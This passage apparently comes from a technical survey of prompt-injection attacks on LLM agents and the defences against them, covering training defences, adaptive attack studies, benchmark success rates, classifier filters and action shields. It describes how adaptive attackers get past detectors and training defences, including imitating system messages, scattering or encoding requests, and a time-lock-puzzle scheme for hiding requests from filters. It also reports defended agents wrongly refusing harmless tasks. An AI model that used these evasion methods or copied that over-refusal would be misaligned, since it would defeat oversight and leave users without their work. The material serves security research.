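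They also tested whether words common in attacks set off false alarms. The reported increase of up to 50% comes from separate filter products. Among the trained models, the largest increase over the undefended version was about 12 percentage points, and Mistral with SecAlign flagged none of the 113 harmless prompts. However, this test asked the models to judge whether a prompt was an injection, not to carry on with a task. The evidence for a shortcut based on position is therefore much stronger than for one based on words.

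*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with SecAlign's, found the position shortcut in a much larger model. The team applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in which an agent uses simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. With no attack present, the undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks and the SecAlign version 6.2%. Tests without tools showed much smaller losses. The SecAlign model scored only half a point lower on MMLU, and its score on a general test of following instructions fell from 44.2% to 38.7%.

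In AgentDojo, the system prompt contains several instructions and the user's request comes after them, so the request is the last instruction in the input. The transcripts show that, because of this order, a model trained only on injections at the end of the input returned an empty message when the user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment.

To remove the shortcut, Chen and colleagues put about half of the training injections at the start of the data. They also replaced SecAlign's preferred and rejected answers, written by an older OpenAI model, with answers the model itself wrote before training, so that it would not partly learn to imitate another model's style. With its own answers but injections only at the end, the model completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks, and it did no better with varied positions and the older model's answers. With both changes, it completed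 84.5%, and the attack success rate was 1.9%, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model.

The rise above the undefended model's 59.8% seems to be a quirk of Llama-3.3-70B, which often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in loops before the training. On the newer Qwen3.6-27B, task completion fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. When Chen and colleagues asked the 70B model to rephrase sentences that were themselves commands, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time after the training, up from 19.8% before. A model that had merely learned to avoid anything resembling an instruction would have done badly on this test.

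Varying the position removes one shortcut the model could learn, but training on a fixed set of simple attacks may leave others. Attacks adapted to Meta-SecAlign still often succeed. *SecPO* (2026) searches for new attacks throughout training. An attacker model proposes several injections for each example, a judge model scores how well each one works on the current model, and the highest-scoring one is used in the next training step. For an 8-billion-weight model, this took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, which a well-funded research group could afford.

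### The Autonomy Tax study

Li and Zhao (2026) make a much broader claim in *The Autonomy Tax*, that defence training both breaks agents in general and makes them less secure. They ran Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with and without defences, and allowed up to ten steps per task. They included the Llama-3.1-8B version of Meta SecAlign. The tasks were harmless, but they added an attack-like phrase to a random 30% of tool results. They also tested the models on 350 hard samples, made up of 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "bypass" and "override".

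| Model | Valid first step | Tasks completed | Hard attacks refused | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 96.9% | 86.6% | 82.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 97.9% | 50.5% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
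| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 6.6% | 36.1% |

The StruQ and SecAlign models failed at the first step on 47–77% of tasks, compared with about 3% for the undefended models. At that step an agent has received only its instructions and the task, so tool results cannot have caused these failures. StruQ models mostly produced malformed tool calls. SecAlign models mostly refused, sometimes claiming to have no access to files even though the prompt listed the file tools. After a failure, the agent software prompted the model to try again. Li and Zhao argue that the model then kept failing the same way until it ran out of steps, as Mistral with SecAlign did on 99% of tasks.

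Their explanation fits Mistral better than Llama. With StruQ, Llama-3 made a valid first step on only 22.7% of tasks but completed 80.4%, so it must have recovered from an invalid first step on at least 57.7% of all tasks.

It's also doubtful that "completed" means the agent did the job. Li and Zhao define it as finishing with a correct result, yet completions and timeouts add up to 100% for every model, so no task was recorded as ending with a wrong answer. Their undefended Llama-3-8B completed 86.6% of the tasks, while Chen and colleagues measured 80.4% on the same benchmark for GPT-5, a far more capable model. Most likely, Li and Zhao counted every run in which the agent declared itself finished. That would also weaken the evidence of recovery, because Llama-3 with StruQ may have finished many tasks badly. The study also reports an average of 5.32 steps per task for undefended Llama-3,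 but its own breakdown of tasks by length allows at most about 4.8.

Attack detection on Llama-3-8B fell from 82.7% to 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign, but this fall depends heavily on how Li and Zhao chose the attacks. They picked 160 of the 289 attacks because undefended models had refused them and defended models had complied, and the other 129 because they got past several defences. The 160 are 55% of the sample, so the selection alone could produce a drop of about the size reported. They chose the harmless texts in a similar way, picking ones that an undefended model handled and a defended one refused. Li and Zhao say the sample is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, not how common they are, but in their abstract and conclusion they present the loss of security as a general result.

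The test also goes beyond what StruQ and SecAlign were built for, which is protecting an honest user from hostile data. In the attack that Li and Zhao work through in detail, the user makes a deceptive request to delete an account, and a model trained to follow the trusted instruction will tend to comply.

The study's version of SecAlign also differs from the original in what it rewards. In the study's example training pair, a file contains an injected command and the user asks for the file's contents. The preferred answer refuses to act on the command and warns about the file, whereas the original SecAlign would reward an answer that only listed the contents. Training on tens of thousands of examples with refusals as the preferred answer could easily make a model refuse its first tool call, so the refusals in this study don't show how the published method behaves.

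Meta SecAlign, the best test of the general claim, completed 85.6% of the tasks, one percentage point less than the undefended Llama-3-8B. The comparison is slightly unfair because Meta SecAlign builds on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, but its completion rate shows no sign of a collapse. It completed 89.7% in a separate run that put tool results in the slot for untrusted data, as its designers intended.

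Li and Zhao's claim is therefore too broad. They tested small models from 2023 and 2024, and the one defence that included a repair for the position shortcut did almost no damage. Chen and colleagues also found little loss on larger, newer models. The evidence does support the narrower claim that defence training on examples that are too uniform can ruin an agent, and that tests on single questions can miss the damage, as the drop from 59.8% to 6.2% on a 70-billion-weight model showed.

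Li and Zhao also object that the slot for untrusted data is circular, because a developer would have to know which text is an attack before putting it there. The email assistant avoids this problem because its software can put every email from the inbox in that slot, hostile or not. The objection is stronger when sources are mixed. If a user copies a stranger's message into their own request, it arrives with the user's authority, and the model hasn't been trained to distrust it. Li and Zhao measured something close to this on a broader set of 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks. Meta SecAlign refused 68.0% of the attacks when they were sent as user messages. It refused 79.6% when they were placed in the slot for untrusted data, which only matched the undefended model's rate.

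## How often prompt injection succeeds, and how it is measured

Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.9% for Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo, using attacks that came with the benchmark. A few months later, another team measured a rate of 96% for the same model, using a program that rewrote the attacks until they worked. Both numbers are probably right. The success rate depends on the attacker, the tasks and the number of attempts as well as the model, and changing any of these can change the rate substantially.

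### Static and adaptive tests

A static test replays a fixed list of attacks, usually ones that worked on an earlier model. It is easy to run, and other people can repeat it and use it to compare models. But developers can train a model on the same kinds of attack, and a real attacker whose first attempt fails will try something else. An adaptive test accounts for this by letting the attacker study the defence, see the result of each attempt and revise the attack.

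Research on image classifiers showed the importance of testing a defence against attacks adapted to it. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many published defences stopped the known versions of this attack but failed once someone adjusted the attack to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that work on language models neglected this lesson. Most defences had been tested only against a fixed list of attacks or a general-purpose search algorithm not adapted to them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, considered this worse than the testing of image classifiers a decade earlier.

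Researchers attacked 12 published defences using four versions of the same loop. The attacker tries candidate texts on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best texts to produce the next batch. In the gradient version, an algorithm uses the model's internal numbers to choose better words. In the reinforcement learning version, the scores are used to train an attacker model. In the search version, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In the last version, people write and revise the texts.

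### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Three of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with special delimiters, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The search attack succeeded against both in about 95% or more of scenarios. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which uses an optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks.

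Another three defences rely on training. Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates of 96% against Meta-SecAlign and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and success in every case they tested against StruQ. Many of the successful attacks imitated system-level messages. StruQ's software can delete reserved marker tokens, but not every piece of ordinary text that resembles a message from the developer. The researchers compare these results with earlier findings on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and only training that kept generating new attacks gave real robustness. SecPO, the 2026 method, takes the second approach by searching for new injections throughout training.

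Four more of the tested defenses are detectors, which are text filters that look for injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker often can't. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many harmless ones.

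The last two defences depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. The reinforcement learning attack got past this check and made the target model do a different classification task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags any tool call that appears in both runs. The search attack succeeded against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker had its details.

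The results for the defences the team tested on AgentDojo also depended on the underlying model. The last column below gives the share of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
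| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The search attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time, while the static attack scored 0% in every row, including the row with no defence. Someone who ran only the static test would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection.

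The table also suggests that Nasr and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the prompting defences add no robustness beyond the model's own. Their conclusion fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Results for a single scenario vary considerably between runs of the search, but a 28-point gap over about 80 scenarios is probably more than chance. Even so, 47% is far too high for an assistant that can send email.

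As a group, the human attackers did better than the programs. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing text that the organisers' software inserted into an agent's tool results. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which challenges had a defence. Together they broke every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search program also attacked, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This compares a crowd with a single run of the program. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

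Most of the human attempts failed, though. Against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked. For GPT-5 behind Protect AI's detector, the rate rounds to 0.0%. The paper reports that people broke those challenges too, which would mean that some submissions succeeded, but fewer than one in 2,000. The same competition therefore produced a success rate of 100% per scenario and well under 1% per attempt on some of the same challenges, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it is.

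Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could break these defences, and deliberately put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power. Even so, where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. An attacker who can open an account with the same product can probably make that many attempts in private before sending anything to a victim.

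The study leaves out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, which are designed in a way that would have blocked most of the chosen attacks. Its results are therefore strong evidence against relying on prompts, training on fixed sets of attacks, or detectors to stop a determined attacker, but they provide little evidence about controls outside the model. The study also tested only models from 2025 and earlier, and the newest models are much harder to attack.

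### Gray Swan's benchmark and the models of 2026

The best public comparison between developers is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the AI security company Gray Swan built with government institutes in Britain and the United States and several model developers. In Gray Swan's competitions, people attacked leading models while the models did realistic work, such as coding, calling tools or operating a graphical desktop. The attackers tried to cause serious harm, including data theft, data deletion and unintended payments. Gray Swan then removed duplicates and kept the attacks that worked well across several models.

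Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results on 1,130 of these attacks in 28 scenarios. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%. The rate was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% for the two other GPT-5.6 models. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

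Anthropic published this comparison, and its own models came out ahead, but the test conditions don't seem to favour them. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's extra safeguards, and the others through their public services, which may include some. Comparable figures from the other developers are harder to find. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent to an outside test in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns of conversation. (That test concerned jailbreaks, so it gives no rate for injection.)

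Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks that people wrote adaptively against other models, and it replays them unchanged. The attacks are unusually good, but the test's weakness is that they don't adapt to a new model. Models that took part in the competitions tend to score worse because participants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore warned in July that the score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't directly comparable, and from September it reported only models that had not been targets.

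The September results, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, come from a larger version of the test, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rates so far, 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best of the other companies' models at 9.2%, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%. But Opus 5's rates were 0.4% on one attempt and 4.8% within 15, and the second figure is more than twice its July result.

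For the Opus 5 test, Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and it now ran the Claude models with Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology classifiers switched on. When one of these classifiers blocks a request, an older model can answer in place of the one being tested, as happens in Anthropic's products. Anthropic found that this made no real difference to the scores of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but did not report its effect on Opus 5's score. The new attacks are the more likely cause of Opus 5's result, although the older model's answers could have contributed.

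Fable 5.1's remaining failures were concentrated on graphical desktops, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The overall figure of 1.0% is therefore of little use to a company that runs an email assistant through ordinary tool calls. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's successor on 9 November.

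### One model, three attackers

Developers also test models against attackers that adapt more than a benchmark can. Gray Swan's Shade is an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. For coding agents, Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new model, with 200 attempts per scenario. Training on the test scenarios gives Shade a large advantage that few real attackers have. But Shade has not adapted to the new model, so this test is easier to withstand than the one Nasr and colleagues ran.

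In July, 0.56% of Shade's attempts succeeded against Opus 5, down from 7.03% against Opus 4.8. Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic also has probes, which are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. With the probes switched on, the success rate fell to 0.18%, and Shade succeeded in only 4 scenarios.

By September, the rate for Opus 5 without probes had risen to 2.68%, and the number of broken scenarios to 27. This was probably because the cybersecurity classifier, which guards against misuse for hacking, had diverted 57% of the answered requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that was easier to hijack. At each model's July rate, this mixture would have given about 4.2%, so the diversion could account for the whole rise. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

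Gray Swan had also trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded on 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and broke all 40 scenarios. Probes reduced the rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke every scenario at least once. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test and doesn't expect real attackers to match it. That seems fair, since Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Still, the low rates in July depended on the strength of the attacker, and a stronger one produced much higher rates within about two months.

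Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 56.87% against the stronger attacker, or 12.80% with probes. Every successful attack came on a request that the classifier had diverted to Opus 4.8, and none came on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted attacks, because the classifier diverted requests that looked like hacking, and those may well have contained the most dangerous injections.

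On graphical desktops, Shade optimises its attacks directly on 14 test cases. The results for Opus 5 there also depended on whether the model reasoned before acting. In Gray Swan's corrected figures, 0.18% of attempts succeeded with thinking and 3.57% without. July's figures had shown little difference because the runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, an error Gray Swan found later. Thinking did not protect Opus 5 from the stronger coding attacker, which did slightly better with thinking on.

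Results for a single model can differ even more between settings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports no successful attacks in its coding test. When the model used a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

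1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5 on Gray Swan's July benchmark, p is 0.2% and k is 15, so the formula gives 3.0%, compared with a reported 2.0%. For Opus 4.6 on the desktop, p is 17.8% and k is 200, so the formula gives almost exactly 100%, compared with a reported 78.6%. The table compares other results in the same way, including the Opus 4.5 results on a Gray Swan benchmark that appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

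| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark, July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, desktop, July | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

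The formula gives too high a number every time because it assumes that all scenarios are equally hard. If scenario i has success rate p_i, the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over the scenarios. This average is lower than the formula's result for the average success rate whenever the rates differ and k is more than 1, and otherwise equal to it. Extra attempts add little in a scenario that the attacker has already broken and nothing in one where no attack works.

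In the clearest case, the last row, Shade made 2,800 attempts against Opus 5, 200 in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 succeeded. All of the successes were in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%, and no attempts succeeded in the other 13. The average of 0.54% therefore doesn't match the rate in any scenario. An attacker with 200 attempts is almost sure to succeed against a company whose product resembles the one weak scenario.

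The result for Opus 4.6 has a similar explanation. If the test used the same 14 scenarios as Anthropic's later ones, 78.6% is 11 of them. Suppose that attempts never succeeded in 3 scenarios and succeeded 22.7% of the time in each of the other 11. The average success rate per attempt would be 17.8%, and 200 attempts would almost certainly break those 11 scenarios, or 78.6% of the total. The real rates surely varied more, but this simple split reproduces both numbers.

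Attempts can also affect one another. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so later attempts are better than the first. An attacker who keeps submitting close variants of one idea gains much less from repetition than the formula predicts. This is a reason to prefer measured rates for many attempts over calculated ones, and to be careful with system cards that give only the single-attempt rate.

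### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

Anthropic's strongest result in July came from agents that use a web browser. The company ran 129 scenarios in Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks, with ten attempts in each. With no safeguards outside the model, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5, 71 against Mythos 5 and 81 against Opus 4.8, all with thinking on. With auto mode, which adds the probes and an action filter, they succeeded in none against Opus 5 or Mythos 5 and in one against Opus 4.8.

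The drop from 71 broken scenarios to none shows that filters can add a lot to a model that is weak on its own, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If an attacker could break a share q of all such scenarios within ten attempts, the chance of seeing no break in 129 independent ones would be (1 − q)^129. That chance is about 7% when q is 2%, and 5% when q is about 2.3%. The result therefore rules out only rates above roughly 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation of this limit.

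The limit of 2.3% is safer than the limit of about 0.23% that using all 1,290 attempts would give. Ten attempts in one scenario share the same task, page and tools, so they provide much less information than ten separate scenarios would.

Both limits apply only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test. In September, Anthropic used a version of the test with 110 scenarios and explained that the attacks had been developed against Opus 4.7, an older model, and then applied to newer ones. Nobody had revised them to get past auto mode. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked much better before an attacker got feedback from them, so the rate could be considerably higher for an attacker who studies auto mode.

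Fable 5.1 again had no failures in 110 scenarios with auto mode on. One attack succeeded against Fable 5, after a classifier had passed the session to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged that all were in low-severity scenarios.

### One attack sent to many users

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks, because an outside attacker usually doesn't know exactly how a target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are reasonable for an attack on one company, but weaker for attacks on a popular product, because an attacker can send the same email to many people and each recipient's assistant gives the attacker another attempt.

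Anthropic writes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it, which is an exaggeration by the company's own figures. If each attempt succeeded at the benchmark's rate for Fable 5.1, 0.1%, a thousand emails would hijack about one assistant, and a hundred thousand would hijack about a hundred. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, a thousand emails would hijack about 31.

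These numbers are rough. Skilled people wrote the benchmark's attacks, and Gray Swan selected ones that worked on several models, so an ordinary spammer would do worse. But 0.1% is an average over many attacks, and a careful attacker would test several privately and send only the best. The same email would also succeed or fail for many recipients at once, since many use the same model with the same settings.

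A one-in-a-thousand chance that an injection succeeds, per hostile email, might be acceptable to one person using an email assistant, depending on what the assistant can do. A company that runs the assistant for a million people has to expect some injections to succeed, and needs to know how much damage a hijacked assistant could do before anyone notices.

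## Filters that screen text and block actions

A developer who expects some injections to succeed against the model can add text filters to screen its inputs and outputs, and action filters to screen its tool calls. Most of these filters are trained models, so they miss some attacks and raise false alarms.

### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A text filter uses a classifier trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless. For each new text, the classifier outputs a score that roughly estimates the probability that the text is harmful. The developer chooses a threshold, and the software flags or blocks any text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. The developer needs a better classifier to catch more attacks and flag less harmless text at the same time.

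Suppose a company's email assistants read 100,000 tool results a day, of which 100 contain an attack. The filter detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless texts. It therefore flags 95 attacks and 999 harmless texts, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. In general, if π is the share of texts that contain an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

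πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When attacks are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Catching all 100 attacks would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% would raise that share to about 66%. The 95% detection rate is also too high an estimate if attackers can study the filter, since adaptive attacks got past most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

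How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse for hacking. Anthropic sets them to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that only slightly fools the classifier still yields nothing dangerous. After Amazon researchers found a way around these safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

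At launch, Fable 5's classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous material but gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened protection. Blocked questions go to a less capable Claude model, so a false alarm harms the user less than a refusal would.

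### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic calls these filters Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training examples from a written list of what to allow and block. The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It blocked 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two weaknesses of that design. Attackers could get a harmful request past the prompt classifier by scattering it through a long, harmless-looking text. They could also get the model to answer in coded language, which the answer classifier couldn't interpret without the question. These attacks also made the model perform worse, with two of them lowering Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively.

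The researchers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation while the model is still writing. This cost 50% more than the old pair of classifiers, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final system, that check is a linear probe, which computes

σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of the guarded model's activations at the current token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. It averages over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. If the average is high enough, the software calls a larger classifier and combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

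The probe can have a high false-alarm rate because it only passes exchanges to the larger classifier. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The whole system flagged 0.05%, so its false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%.

To test robustness, Anthropic paid people to look for attacks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack worked on a question if the answer had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

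| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

One vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks is a strong result, and no attack on the final system worked on all eight questions. But the counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the final system were only as robust as the one before it, testers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The reductions in cost and false alarms are much better established than the final system's gain in robustness over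 the previous one. Experts outside the bounty programme also found jailbreaks for the system with two exchange classifiers. These worked on most of the target questions but took considerable effort and automated tools.

A filter that misses few weapons questions may still protect an email assistant poorly, because an injected request to forward an invoice contains no dangerous knowledge.

### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

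A filter has to use much less computing power than the model it guards, or it would double the computation needed for every answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can let some attacks through no matter how much the filter is trained.

Their main theorem starts from any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. It states that there is a model, and an attacker who writes prompts about as quickly as the harmless source, such that the attacker's prompts can make the model produce harmful output and no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell them from harmless ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. The standard candidate is to compute

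r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way is to square r again and again, t times in a row, and extra processors don't help. Whoever chose the primes can reduce the enormous exponent first and get the answer almost at once.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key, which makes the request look like random numbers. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, so the attacker substitutes the encrypted request for them and generates a text that looks ordinary. The target model in the proof recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that can't perform the t squarings needed to solve the puzzle detects nothing unusual.

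Ball and colleagues built this model for the purpose and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, as when attackers stole more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016 through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. The theorem doesn't show that any commercial model can be attacked this way. A second theorem covers filters on the model's output, including filters that run for longer than the model. It relies on an equally artificial definition of harm, under which an answer is harmful if it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution.

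The scattered requests that got past Anthropic's prompt classifier are a milder, real-world example of the same gap, because the model could reassemble text that the filter didn't. The theorem leaves several ways to narrow this gap. A developer can use a filter as powerful as the model, which takes more compute, or one that reads the model's internals, as Anthropic's probe does. A request that the model has decoded may show up in its activations even if it is hidden in the prompt.

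Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe. The theorem doesn't establish this for filters that check actions. However well an attacker hides an instruction to send the inbox to a stranger, the tool call has to contain the stranger's address, which a filter can check.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

Researchers worked on action filters before anyone connected language models to email. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, which is dangerous if it controls a car or a water tank. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a shield, a program that prevents the agent from breaking a given safety rule both while it learns and afterwards.

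The developer writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. One example is that whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds. The developer also supplies a simplified model of how the environment responds to actions. An algorithm then treats the agent and the environment as opponents in a game. It starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and removes any from which the environment could force a violation. Removing one state may make others unsafe, so the algorithm repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. From any state that remains, the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.

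The shield allows only actions that keep the system within those states. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose and replace the action only if it is unsafe. Because the algorithm looks ahead, a shielded car brakes while it can still stop before a cliff. The guarantee holds for any agent, including a badly trained or malicious one.

A shield's guarantee holds only if the developer's model of the environment allows for everything the real environment might do. If the road is icier than the model allows, a shielded car can still go over a cliff. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) deals with environments where chance affects the outcome and the goal is to limit the probability of harm.

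The guarantee also needs a rule that a program can check, and some rules for language-model agents qualify. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that must not cancel a flight if the passenger has already flown part of it. Software can look this up before it runs the cancellation. When such rules were only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks across three benchmarks.

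An email assistant can be checked against the rule "never write to anyone outside the contact list", but not against "forward only what the user would want forwarded". Nobody has a complete model of what a sent email might lead to, either. Developers use classifiers for judgements of this kind, without a guarantee that the assistant will follow the rule.

### Classifiers that judge tool calls

LlamaFirewall, an open-source system from Meta, combines classifiers that detect injections with a language model that checks whether the agent's behaviour is still aligned with its task. Anthropic has published more detailed measurements of Claude Code's auto mode, which divides the work similarly.

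Auto mode's action filter receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the filter to approve an action, and leaves out tool results because they can contain injected instructions. If an injected instruction makes the agent send passwords to an unknown website, the filter doesn't receive the instruction, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this.

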